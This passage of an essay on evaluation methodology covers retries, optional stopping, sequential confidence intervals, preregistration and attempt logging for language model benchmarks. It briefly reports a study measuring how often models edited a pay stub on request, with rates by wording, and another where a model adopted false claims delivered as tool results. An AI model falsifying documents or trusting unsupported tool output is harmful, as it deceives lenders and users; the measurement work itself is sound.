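| Ren and colleagues | All 30 trials of one model, after rate-limit errors | Five trials remain unresolved |

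Zhu and Wang have the strictest rule about which failures can be replaced. The same question takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so it may exceed a model's input limit in Thai but not in English. Replacing or omitting such an attempt would hide one of the effects they want to measure. They therefore count every crash and timeout as a failure once the software has begun to check the request's length and content. For faults before that point, one replacement per run is probably enough. They plan at least 47,520 runs, and if 1% of launches had such a fault, only about five runs would fail twice.

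Xu and Chen can repeat a request with little risk of bias because their set-up is almost free of chance. They run models at temperature 0 on software that gives the same output whatever the batch size. In their fourth study they reran 12 sets of 400 questions and every comparison matched, so a second try can't produce a luckier answer. In their second study, the machine shut down because the account ran out of money. They discarded the interrupted evaluation and reran it from the beginning, after checking that 900 earlier requests per model gave identical outputs on the new machine. Few evaluators of commercial models can repeat a request this safely.

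Agarwal and Jain used the first fair result in time order, which prevents the evaluator from choosing among several reruns. They set this rule after rate limits had spoiled much of their second round of attempts but before they started the reruns. Their published rule doesn't limit the number of reruns, though they used no results from after the second rerun.

The large number of reruns also undermined the study's randomisation. The second round had 150 attempts, 30 in each of five conditions, and 125 of the results came from reruns. The condition without any intervention kept 25 of its original 30 results. The other four kept none, and one of them relied entirely on the second set of reruns. Agarwal and Jain had randomised the order of the conditions so that changes in the service would affect all of them alike, but after the reruns the conditions differed in when they ran as well as in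 what they tested. Rerunning all five conditions together would have avoided this.

*ThunderSync*'s rule is the best at keeping the denominator fixed, but a single broken task can delay the whole result. One benchmark in that study has 66 tasks, so one missing task could change the score by at most 1.5 points. Publishing a result marked as incomplete, with bounds on the score, seems more useful than waiting indefinitely.

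The pay-stub study shows what can happen without a rule. Ren and colleagues planned 450 trials, ten for each of 15 models with each of three wordings. A Mistral model hit rate limits, so they repeated all 30 of its trials, for a total of 480 attempts. They ended up with 445 usable trials and five they couldn't resolve.

They had no preregistered rule for choosing between the two sets of records, and reconstructed one afterwards. For each trial, they kept the first record that either had no error or showed the model trying to edit the pay stub before the error. The second condition depends on the outcome, because a record interrupted by a connection failure counted only if the model had already tried to make the edit. The rule can therefore only raise the measured rate of editing.

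In this case, the effect was small. Only two trials entered through the second part of the rule, and Ren and colleagues disclosed the problem and calculated bounds for the five missing ones. The last column below shows what the rates would have been without those two trials:

| Wording of the request | Reported rate | Bounds over all 150 trials | Without the two trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a loan application | 21/149 (14.1%) | 14.0–14.7% | 14.1% |
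| No reason given | 49/148 (33.1%) | 32.7–34.0% | 32.7% |
| To correct a printing error | 98/148 (66.2%) | 65.3–66.7% | 66.0% |

The differences between the wordings are far larger than any the missing trials could produce. The results for Mistral's model alone are less clear because it lacks two of its ten trials with each of the last two wordings, which leaves each of those rates uncertain across a range of 20 percentage points.

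### Studies that allow no retries

An evaluator can also set R to zero. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 would accept an unsupported claim more readily if it arrived as the result of a database lookup. Each trial consisted of one request, with no retries. In the first study, the model adopted the false claim in 14 of 24 trials when it came from the lookup and in none of 22 when it came from one of the model's own earlier messages. Two more trials using an earlier message had no usable answer. Even if the model had adopted the claim in both, the gap would still have been 12 out of 24, or 50 percentage points. For the second study, Bronder registered in advance that any missing result would count against his hypothesis, but none were missing.

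Bronder also had a strict rule for technical failures, which stopped the first runs of the second and third studies after three requests in a row failed to get through. He closed both runs, tested the connection outside the experiment, and registered new runs with new random seeds and identifiers. No trial from a closed run entered the results. This is a good way to continue after a limit has stopped an evaluation, because the old run stays on record and the new one starts from zero.

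Not replacing invalid attempts suits short, cheap requests, but it would leave too many cells incomplete for long agent tasks. With N = 5 and an invalid rate of 10%, 41% of cells would be incomplete.

### Settings in evaluation software

Evaluation software has its own rules for errors, and its defaults may not match the policy. Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, is an example. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* describes a setting called `fail_on_error`, which determines when errors stop an evaluation. Inspect uses the word "sample" for one run of a task:

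| Value | Effect |
|---|---|
| `True` (the default) | The evaluation stops at the first sample with an error |
| `False` | Errors never stop the evaluation |
| `0.1` | The evaluation fails if more than 10% of samples have errors |
| `5` | The evaluation fails if more than five samples have errors |

Inspect displays a warning about samples with errors but doesn't score them. An evaluator who tolerates errors in 10% of samples could lose 50 of 500 and still get a score. If 225 of the other 450 succeeded, that score would be 50%. Over all 500 samples, it would be 45% if the lost samples all counted as failures and 55% if they all counted as successes. The threshold applies to the evaluation as a whole, so all 50 errors could fall on the ten hardest tasks. It is useful for detecting a high invalid rate, but each cell still needs its own cap on replacements.

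The evaluator can resume a failed evaluation with the command `eval-retry`. The command keeps completed samples, including those where the model failed the task, and doesn't rerun them. It writes a new log and leaves the old one in place. The evaluator can run the command again if the evaluation fails again, so someone has to add up the launches across all the logs and compare the total with A.

Inspect treats limits on time, messages and tokens differently from errors. A sample that reaches one of these limits still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect", which fits the rule that an exhausted budget is a valid failure. The evaluator can limit time with either `time_limit`, which counts all elapsed time, or `working_limit`, which excludes time spent waiting for shared resources or retrying after rate limits. `working_limit` is fairer to a model on a busy server, but for a few providers Inspect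 can't detect retries inside the provider's software, so it counts them as working time.

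## Stopping at the target whatever the results show

Once a cell has its N valid attempts, the evaluator stops, even if the results are disappointing or erratic. Deciding whether to run more attempts after looking at the results so far is called optional stopping. It can bias a score even if the evaluator counts and reports every attempt.

In an earlier example, an evaluator kept the first run if it scored above the model's true average, and otherwise discarded it and reported a second run. This made the reported score 0.4 standard deviations too high on average. Averaging the two runs instead of discarding the first only halves this bias, to 0.2, because low first runs are averaged with a second run while high first runs are still reported alone.

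### Repeated looks in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers faced this problem early because they have a good reason to check results before a trial ends. If one treatment is clearly worse, it is wrong to keep giving it to patients. But when two treatments work equally well, a significance test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding a difference, so each extra check makes a false positive more likely.

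Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of the effect in 1969. If two treatments are equally good and researchers test the accumulating data five times, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is about 14%. Ludbrook, in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003), reproduces their figures for a test after every pair of patients:

| Number of tests | False positives, measured quantity | False positives, yes-or-no outcome |
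|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The last column is closer to a language model evaluation, where most attempts are scored as pass or fail. The error grows more slowly there because the first few tests have too few pass-or-fail results to reach significance.

Medical researchers addressed this by planning the looks and making each test stricter. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall error at 5%. For five looks, Ludbrook gives a threshold of 1.6%. McPherson also wanted a trial's protocol to state the number and timing of the looks.

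Ludbrook complained that laboratory scientists were doing the same thing secretly and without any correction. He was more lenient towards researchers who complete a planned sample, narrowly miss significance, recalculate the sample size and continue. He reports the argument that their final test needs no adjustment, but simulations in *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) suggest that it does. In one, a researcher tests 20 people per condition, stops if the difference is significant, and otherwise adds ten more per condition and tests again. That single extra look raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 7.7%. Starting with ten people per condition and testing again after every ten, up to 50, raised it to 14.3%. Testing after every additional person per condition raised it to 22%.

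Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at the results. They also ran a real experiment with 20 students and, by combining this flexibility with other undisclosed choices, obtained a statistically significant result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

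Their first requirement is that authors must decide the rule for ending data collection before it begins, and report it. "The rule itself is secondary," they write, and it can be as simple as "We decided to collect 100 observations" or collecting as many as possible before the end of term. Some language model evaluators already work this way. Zhu and Wang's plan for comparing languages, for example, forbids extending the study after an interim look at the results.

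### Adding attempts when the first ones disagree

Evaluators of language models often continue for the more innocent reason that their results vary. Suppose they run three attempts at a task, stop if all three agree, and otherwise run two more and report the mean of all five. This rule biases the score, even though it treats successes and failures alike and adds attempts where the model is least predictable.

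If a model's true success rate on the task is 70%, the two extra attempts made after mixed initial results add 1.4 successes on average.

| First three attempts | Probability | Average rate reported | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 0.7³ = 34.3% | 3/3 = 100% | 34.3 points |
| Two successes | 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% | (2 + 1.4)/5 = 68% | 30.0 points |
| One success | 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 18.9% | (1 + 1.4)/5 = 48% | 9.1 points |
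| No successes | 0.3³ = 2.7% | 0/3 = 0% | 0 points |

The contributions add up to 73.4%, which is 3.4 points too high. The error comes from the cells where the evaluator stopped early. Two more attempts would have lowered the average of the cells at 100% to 88% and raised the average of the cells at 0% to 28%. At a true rate of 70%, far more cells stop at 100% than at 0%, so leaving out the extra attempts makes the overall score too high.

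At a true rate of 30%, successes and failures swap places, and the average reported rate is 26.6%. If one model succeeds 70% of the time and another 30%, the true gap of 40 points becomes 46.7. For any true rate *p*, the bias is

$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{2}{5}\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Suppose each cell stops after three attempts if they all agree, and otherwise runs to five. This rule pushes the average measured pass rate away from 50%. The bias is zero when the true rate is 50% and largest, at 3.8 points, when the true rate is about 79% or 21%. The rule also makes models look more consistent than they are. At a true rate of 70%, 34.3% of cells get a perfect score, compared with 16.8% if every cell had five attempts.

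Dividing all successes by all attempts across the benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because tasks with mixed results get more attempts and therefore more weight. Suppose the model's success rate is 95% on half of the tasks and 50% on the other half, so the true average is 72.5%. The easier tasks get 3.3 attempts on average and the others 4.5, so the pooled rate is about 69%.

If the evaluator wrote the rule down, however, there is an exact correction. Every cell gets its first three attempts whatever happens, so the average of those three is unbiased. The evaluator could simply report it, but this would waste the other two results. A better estimate uses the total over five attempts and averages over all the orders in which it could have arisen. With four successes out of five, for example, the one failure must have been among the first three, or the evaluator would have stopped. The first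 three therefore contained two successes, and the estimate is 2/3. The other totals work the same way:

| Successes in five attempts | Ordinary mean | Unbiased estimate under this rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1/3 = 33.3% |
| 2 | 40% | 4/9 = 44.4% |
| 3 | 60% | 5/9 = 55.6% |
| 4 | 80% | 2/3 = 66.7% |

Cells that stopped after three attempts keep their result of 0% or 100%. With these estimates, the average is exactly 70% when the true rate is 70%.

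### Stopping at the first success

A much larger bias arises if the evaluator keeps going until the model succeeds and then divides successes by attempts. A success on the first attempt gives 100%, on the second 50% and on the third 33.3%. If the true rate is 10%, these outcomes have probabilities of 10%, 9% and 8.1%, so they contribute 10, 4.5 and 2.7 points to the average. The first attempt alone has already contributed the whole of the true rate. The complete sum is

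$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,p(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p}$$

which is 25.6% for *p* = 0.1, more than two and a half times the true rate. An absolute attempt limit helps only a little. If the evaluator gives up after seven attempts and records 0%, the average is still 22.1%.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published a correction in 1945. If the plan is to continue until the model has succeeded *r* times, and this takes *n* attempts, the unbiased estimate is

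$$\hat{p} = \frac{r-1}{n-1}$$

Sampling always ends on a success, so Haldane's formula leaves the last attempt out of both counts. The formula requires a target of at least two successes. For *r* = 2, the chance that the second success comes on attempt *n* is (*n* − 1)*p*²(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−2</sup>. Multiplying by the estimate 1/(*n* − 1) cancels the first factor, and the sum over all *n* is *p*²/*p* = *p*, so the estimate is unbiased. If the second success comes on the 15th attempt, the ordinary rate is 2/15, or 13.3%, and Haldane's estimate is 1/14, or 7.1%.

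Stopping at the first success does no harm if the evaluator reports pass@k and fixed *k* beforehand, because one success is enough to pass and later attempts can't change that.

### Halting after poor results

An evaluator may also stop early because a model is doing badly. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) describe a method for building agent benchmarks and use it to create ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in the business software Odoo. They tested 12 combinations of a model and an interface, and planned five attempts per task with no retries, or 1,500 attempts per combination. They halted the runs in which two open-weight models operated the software through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes, after more than 500 attempts had earned no points.

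They labelled the two results as partial and left them out of the headline averages, which cover the 15,000 attempts of the ten complete combinations. Agents obeyed every constraint in 25.9% of those attempts and found the best possible solution in 17.4%. The two halted combinations had 1,159 attempts between them. If each had continued to 1,500 attempts and kept failing, the averages over all 12 combinations would have been 21.6% and 14.5%.

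Halting was reasonable, because another 1,841 attempts would have cost money and probably added only zeros. Leaving the two combinations out of the average is harder to justify, because the evaluators excluded them for scoring zero. It would be better to register a rule such as "halt if the first attempt at each of the 300 tasks fails" and to count a halted combination as zero in the average. The report should still say that the zero is uncertain, since even 500 failures don't rule out rare successes.

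### The case for sampling until the estimate is precise

The main argument against a fixed N is that it wastes attempts. Once a model has solved a task several times in a row, another attempt adds little. A fixed N may also allow too few attempts for an unpredictable task. *Knowing When to Stop*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, presents optstop, a tool that keeps running attempts only while the result is uncertain. It works with the institute's Inspect software.

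Optstop regularly recalculates a credible interval, the range that contains the true score with a stated probability (97% by default), given the data and some starting assumptions. It stops sampling when the interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chose, such as 5 percentage points. It applies this test to individual tasks and to groups of tasks, such as one model's results on one benchmark. For groups, it assumes that the tasks' success rates come from a common distribution, so results on some tasks help to estimate the others. It also stops sampling if the interval stops shrinking before it reaches the chosen width.

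Toby Pilditch, who created optstop, tested it in nine settings. Three used pass-or-fail scores, three used ordered categories and three used continuous scores. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten attempts per task. Pilditch ran all the attempts and noted where optstop would have stopped, so the scores from the shortened and full runs came from the same data. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts across all nine settings, and 59% to 84% in the pass-or-fail settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortened and full runs' scores differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

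These savings are large, but much of the reduction comes from comparing optstop with a plan that made more attempts than it needed. Pilditch also calculated plain averages at the same reduced numbers of attempts, taking the tasks in 100 random orders. For pass-or-fail scores, these averages were within 0.017 of the full result, so a smaller fixed N, or fewer tasks, would have done nearly as well. The advantage of optstop is that the evaluator doesn't need to know beforehand how small a sample will be enough.

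The savings also apply only when an overall score is enough. In the three settings with continuous scores, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 attempts, before it had tried all 200 tasks. Many cells had no attempts, so the results couldn't show whether the model can do a particular task.

### Why a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule

Optstop relies on the stopping rule principle, which says that the reason for stopping doesn't change the evidence the data provide. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate is before seeing the data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data at each success rate, and rescales the result to get the posterior, which describes how plausible each success rate is afterwards.

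Suppose a model has succeeded twice in 15 attempts. If the evaluator had planned 15 attempts, the likelihood of a success rate *p* is 105*p*²(1 − *p*)<sup>13</sup>. If the plan was to stop at the second success, it is 14*p*²(1 − *p*)<sup>13</sup>. The two differ only by a constant factor, which cancels when the posterior is normalized, so the posterior is the same. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally plausible, the posterior mean is 3/17, or 17.6%, under either plan, but the unbiased estimate is 13.3% under the first plan and 7.1% under the second.

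This disagreement dates back to the medical work on repeated looks. Anscombe (1963), reviewing Armitage's book *Sequential Medical Trials*, argued that error rates over imagined repetitions are the wrong basis for interpreting an experiment and that researchers should use the likelihood instead. This view is appealing because an evaluator's private intentions don't change what the model did in those 15 attempts.

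The principle holds only if the decision to stop depends solely on data that the analysis includes, so it doesn't justify dropping attempts, and only if the prior doesn't depend on the results. Pilditch acknowledges that optstop breaks the second condition in its decisions about individual tasks, because it adjusts the prior to the success rate so far. The defence is that this adjustment fades as attempts accumulate, and that decisions about whole groups use a fixed prior. Optstop also assumes that the tasks in a group are interchangeable and come in random order. If a benchmark lists its easy tasks first, the tool may stop before it reaches the hard ones. Inspect can shuffle the tasks but doesn't do so by default.

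### The frequentist reply

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it would be wrong over many uses. The posterior in the example is correct if the prior is, but nobody knows the right prior for a new model on a new benchmark. An evaluator can also abuse the principle by sampling until the 95% credible interval excludes zero. With a flat prior and normally distributed data, this will eventually produce a "difference" between two identical models. Optstop is much less exposed to this problem because it uses the interval's width, not its position relative to zero.

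However, a rule that stops sampling once the interval is narrow enough still depends partly on the results. With pass-or-fail results, intervals are narrower near 0% and 100%, so sampling tends to end sooner when the early attempts nearly all pass or nearly all fail. Stopping when three attempts agree has the same weakness in a cruder form. Optstop's samples are usually large enough to keep the effect small.

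Pilditch's own simulations include a frequentist check, in which intervals with a nominal probability of 94% contained the true average only about 80% of the time. Early stopping can't be the cause, since every simulated task had ten attempts. The shortfall seems to arise because the intervals describe benchmark accuracy (the model's success on the sampled tasks), but Pilditch compared them with generalized accuracy (its average over all possible tasks). In this simulation, the choice of tasks added as much variance as the attempts did, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of √2. That alone would reduce 94% to about 82%. An evaluator who uses optstop to make claims about tasks in general should therefore expect its intervals to be too narrow.

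Rare successes are a further difficulty. In a simulation of a model that succeeded in 0.65% of attempts, the tool without its safeguard stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. The safeguard delays stopping by multiplying the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is very low. With it, the tool ran for 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. But the safeguard in this test applied to estimates below 10%, and the default threshold is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger it under the default setting. For a dangerous capability, choosing a large N in advance is safer.

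### Intervals that stay valid at any stopping time

Frequentists have their own way to allow continuous monitoring. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one sample size, chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each result, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. If C<sub>*t*</sub> is the interval after *t* results and θ is the true value, then

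$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 0.95$$

The evaluator can check the results after every attempt and stop for any reason, because the guarantee holds at every possible stopping point. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces the idea back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967. The older medical designs control the error only for checks scheduled in advance.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a proposed success rate *m*, starting with a wealth of 1. After each attempt, the software multiplies this wealth by 1 + λ(*X* − *m*), where *X* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the attempt. If *m* is the true rate, the gambler's expected wealth never grows, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator rejects *m* if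 the wealth reaches 20. The values of *m* that the evaluator hasn't rejected form the confidence sequence.

For example, take *m* = 50% and λ = 1, so each success multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each failure halves it. Eight successes in a row bring it to 25.6, which is enough to reject 50%. An ordinary one-sided test would reject 50% after five, because five successes in a row have only a 1 in 32 chance at that rate. But that test is valid only if the evaluator had planned exactly five attempts. The three extra successes are needed because the evaluator is allowed to stop at any time.

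Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used confidence sequences to test simulated models on 500 questions, stopping when the interval was narrow enough. They compared choosing each question at random with more elaborate methods, some of which used older models' results to predict which questions would be informative. No method was always best, and random choice was often competitive. The share of runs in which the intervals always contained the true score was consistent with the guaranteed 95%. This is a rough check, because one set of experiments had 50 runs per setting and the other only 16. Their software also tests only a limited grid of possible scores, and they warn that this shortcut doesn't preserve the guarantee in general.

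A confidence sequence makes the interval valid but doesn't correct the bias in the average. If an evaluator stops at the first success, on attempt *n*, and reports a success rate of 1/*n*, that estimate is still biased.

### Watching a leaderboard

Repeated looks are especially tempting when several models are competing. Operators score the models on one batch of questions after another, stop when the ranking seems clear and continue if two models are close. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured how often this leads to false claims. They simulated models answering 2,000 questions and checked the rankings 200 times, once every ten questions. Standard methods gave each model a range of possible ranks, with an intended error rate of 5% for the whole table. Khosravi and Huo compared two of these with their own method. The table shows how often at least one claim was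 wrong at some point:

| Six simulated models | Standard method, exact test | Standard method, approximate test | Khosravi and Huo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally good | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Some tied in pairs | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Each 0.4 points apart | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

When the results for six equal models were checked only once, as planned, the standard methods were wrong 3.3% and 3.6% of the time, and the rest of the error came from checking repeatedly.

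For every ordered pair of models, their method has a gambler who bets that the first will outscore the second on the next question. The software considers every possible ranking, including ties. If a ranking is correct, the gamblers betting on a model that is no better than its rival shouldn't get rich. If those gamblers' average wealth reaches 20, the software permanently eliminates that ranking. It reports a claim such as "model A is better than model B" only if the claim holds in every remaining ranking.

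Khosravi and Huo also replayed the results of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through the question set MMLU, their method had confirmed half of the 190 pairwise orderings among the twenty best models. Halfway through ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it had confirmed none, so a ranking published at that point would have had little support. Identifying which models were in the top three took only 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation, because the software could stop testing most models early. The method doesn't cover models that join later or questions chosen according to earlier results, and a standard method confirms more if the operator plans a single early look at the results.

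These experiments stop after a number of questions rather than a number of attempts, but an evaluator could also fix the number of attempts per question. The method accepts any score between 0 and 1, so the evaluator could make five attempts at each question, use their average as the score and let the number of questions depend on the results.

### When to use each

A fixed N suits most evaluations with a few attempts per cell. Adaptive stopping would save few attempts, since the rule of three attempts plus two uses an average of 4.3 at a success rate of 70%, compared with a fixed five. A fixed N also treats every model and task the same, and an auditor can check it by counting the valid attempts in each cell.

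Adaptive rules are worth using when attempts are expensive, when the evaluator needs only an overall score, or when a ranking may become clear long before the end. They work less well if every category of task needs its own guarantee. Hait calculates that, in a simple case with ten equally important categories, building the overall interval from ten separate confidence sequences makes it at least 3.2 times as wide, so reaching a given precision takes at least ten times as much data.

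Adaptive rules are also harder to audit. When Pilditch reinstalled optstop and repeated a test on three benchmarks, the test used 521 attempts instead of 608 because the models' answers had varied. Both totals are correct, so an auditor can't tell from the count alone whether the evaluator stopped at the right moment. The auditor has to run the recorded results through the same version of the software, in the same order and with the same random seed. The evaluator should therefore register these details along with the target width, the prior, how often the software checks the interval, the maximum number of attempts and the formula for the final estimate.

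A registered adaptive rule, analysed with statistics that account for it, prevents selective stopping as well as a fixed N does. The problem is deciding whether to continue or stop without a registered rule. Suppose a cell has four successes in five attempts, with the one failure among the first three. The unbiased estimate is 80% if the evaluator had always planned five attempts, but 67% if they added the last two because the first three results were mixed. The five results are the same in both cases, so a reader can tell which estimate applies only if the rule was written beforehand.

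## Registering the policy and reporting every attempt

An evaluator who writes N, R and A in a private file can't prove they chose them before seeing the results. Preregistration means recording the plan, with a date others can check, before the data exist. Readers also need a log of every attempt, because a plan alone doesn't show whether the evaluator followed it.

### A model registration

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare three models on 40 programming tasks, using the policy of five valid attempts, two replacements and seven attempts in all. A short registration could read:

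| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Cells | Models A, B and C, in the exact versions listed, each attempt the same 40 tasks without web access. This makes 120 cells. |
| Order of runs | There are five rounds. In each round, every model attempts every task once, in an order that a program draws from random seed 4821. Replacements run at the end of the round. |
| Valid attempts | A program applies the attached validity table. An event that is not in the table does not make an attempt invalid. |
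| Limits | N = 5, R = 2 and A = 7 for each cell. Every launch counts towards A, including attempts that we stop early or void later. |
| Incomplete cells | A cell that reaches a limit with fewer than five valid attempts stays in the average. We will report bounds for its missing results. |
| Main measure | Each model's pass@1, averaged over all 40 tasks with equal weight. |
| Access to scores | Nobody sees a score until all 120 cells have closed. Anyone who rules on validity sees the logs without the grades. |
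| Pilot | We made 90 attempts on 10 other tasks and then raised the memory limit. These attempts do not count. |
| Changes | We will date any change, explain it, state which results we had already seen, and also report the result under the original rule. |

The rounds keep the three models' attempts close together in time, so a slow server or a change in outside software should affect all three models about equally. Hiding the scores until the end removes the temptation to adjust a rule partway through. The evaluator still has to check the grading program, but can use the pilot tasks for that. An evaluator who prefers an adaptive stopping rule would register it in place of N.

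The plan needs to name the main measure because the same data can look good or bad depending on which measure is used. Zhu and Zhang sent a model 100 ranking requests and repeated them, unchanged, at least 24 hours later. The model returned the same complete ranking for 78 requests, made the same first choice for 95, and put 98.6% of all pairs of answers in the same order. Zhu and Zhang had registered the complete ranking as their measure, with a pass mark of 99%, so the model failed. If they had chosen the measure after seeing the results, they could have called the model nearly stable.

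Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a longer template. Researchers record the full text of every prompt, the temperature, the limits on tokens, time and retries, and how they will handle refused or malformed responses. They also report how many prompts and models they tried during development, and whether those trials influenced the hypotheses. They can let a decision depend on a pilot, such as using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%, as long as they register the condition first.

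### A date that others can check

A private file is poor evidence because its owner can edit it and reset its date. An outside registry avoids this by storing a dated copy that the evaluator can't change. Vaccaro recommends OSF Registries, which holds more than 100,000 public registrations, mostly from the social and behavioural sciences.

Evaluators who need to keep their tasks secret can publish a hash instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common method SHA-256 produces a 64-character fingerprint, which changes completely if a single letter of the file changes. The evaluator publishes the hash before the first attempt, somewhere they can't backdate it, and releases the file later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. If outsiders could guess the file's contents, the evaluator should add random text to the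 file before computing the hash, so that nobody can test guesses against it.

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) uploaded a snapshot of their protocol, code and list of inputs to a code repository before collecting data. For one of their two studies, they also set the software to start only if its files matched the snapshot. This check is useful because a date proves only that a plan existed, not that the evaluator's software followed it. However, a repository provides weaker evidence than a registry, because the date on a snapshot comes from the author's own computer and the repository's owner can rewrite its history. Depositing a second copy with a registry or public archive solves both problems.

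### The case for registering cheap experiments

Vaccaro writes about behavioural experiments, such as economic games, in which language models replace human participants. Researchers can choose from many reasonable models, prompts and settings, and trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies. They can therefore search, perhaps without realising it, until they find the result they expected, and the published paper will show only the final combination.

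Vaccaro showed how much room this leaves for selective reporting by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. Of the 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis tested, some showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed the effect and presented them as a robustness check.

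The economist John Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration is of little use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense used to discourage researchers from trying everything. Vaccaro's reply is convincing where readers see only the final version of an experiment. Horton and colleagues are right that anyone can repeat a one-dollar experiment, and independent repetition is better evidence than a registration. But many agent evaluations cost more. The game runs in Lencevicius's comparison of memory methods cost about $508, and few readers would pay that to check a result.

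Sharing the code doesn't replace registration either. It lets others repeat the version the researchers chose, but doesn't show how many versions the researchers tried before choosing it.

As Vaccaro acknowledges, standard benchmarks leave fewer choices open than behavioural experiments do, because the tasks and grading are already fixed. An attempt-count policy fixes the number of runs, the retries and the exclusions, which benchmarks usually don't specify.

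Evidence from other fields is encouraging but indirect. Vaccaro cites studies showing that preregistered research reports smaller effects and more null results than other research, as one would expect if registration reduces selective reporting. However, researchers choose whether to register, so those who do may also differ in how carefully they work or which questions they ask.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

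A researcher who has tried many prompts on current models can register only the one that worked. A stricter form of registration makes this less useful by reserving the main test for a model that doesn't exist yet, so the researcher can't tune the prompt on it. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs it on the first of these to come out.

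A test of this proposal used 20 models from four providers, 11 ways of setting up the analysis and two tasks with known true answers. When a set-up produced a manipulated result on one model, the result failed to carry over to the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. The researchers also registered an experiment and then waited for a new model. Of the seven set-ups that had produced the manipulated result on the earlier model, six failed to produce it on the new one.

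This method would still have let through more than a quarter of the manipulated results in the main test. It also constrains only the choices made before the new model's release. Once the model is available, an evaluator can run the registered procedure five times and report the best run, so the plan still needs N, R and A. Waiting for the next model also doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to release or buy the current one.

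### Keeping the attempt log

The attempt log should contain an entry for every launch, including the ones that came to nothing. Before each launch, the software checks that the cell hasn't reached its limit, reserves the next number and writes it to the log with the cell and the time. Only then does it start the attempt. When the attempt ends, the software adds the outcome as a new entry and leaves the old one as it was. For the evaluation registered above, part of the log might look like this, with the two entries for each attempt on one line:

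| Number | Cell | Reserved at | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | Model B, task 17 | 14:02:10 | Agent finished | Valid |
| 213 | Model A, task 31 | 14:02:14 | Host machine failed | Invalid |
| 214 | Model C, task 5 | 14:02:15 | None | Unresolved |
| 251 | Model A, task 31 | 15:10:40 | Agent finished; replaces 213 | Valid |

If the software wrote to the log only at the end of an attempt, attempt 214 would not appear there. It counts towards the cell's limit whether someone stopped it because the agent was doing badly or the logging machine lost power. The policy should state how to score such an attempt. On a test of usefulness, it is safest to count it as a failure unless other records show a fault listed in the validity table. On a test of dangerous abilities, it is safer to treat the result as missing and report bounds.

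Zhu and Zhang kept a log like this for their tests of whether models give stable rankings. It covers 52,988 attempts, each of them a single request to a model rather than a complete agent run. The total breaks down as

$$52{,}574 \text{ responses} + 413 \text{ transport failures} + 1 \text{ unresolved} = 52{,}988$$

The unresolved attempt has a reserved number but no outcome because something interrupted it. A log of outcomes alone would have totaled 52,987, with no sign that an attempt was missing.

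A request can get a response without producing a usable result. In one later batch, all 100 requests got responses, but none was usable because a setting had never reached the server. A study can also make many attempts and still have a small sample. Zhu and Zhang stress that their two main results rest on 31 groups of answers and 100 repeated requests. They kept the records of everything they excluded and published a list of them with the reason for each exclusion.

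Two of Zhu and Zhang's accidents show how a counter or a limit can fail. In one experiment, two copies of the program ran at the same time and wrote to the same folder. A batch planned for 100 requests received 285, and 21 test items ended up with conflicting results. They voided all 385 of that day's attempts and repeated the day under a new identifier. To avoid this, a single program should assign all the attempt numbers. In the other case, a program meant to keep batches at least two hours apart couldn't read their identifiers, so it let one start about ten minutes after another. They rewrote it to refuse anything it can't read. A program that enforces an attempt limit should likewise launch nothing if it can't read the log.

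An evaluator could still delete entries from the log before publishing it. If the entries are numbered, a deletion leaves a gap unless the evaluator renumbers the rest. Publishing a hash of the log at the end of each day would expose any later change to that day's entries.

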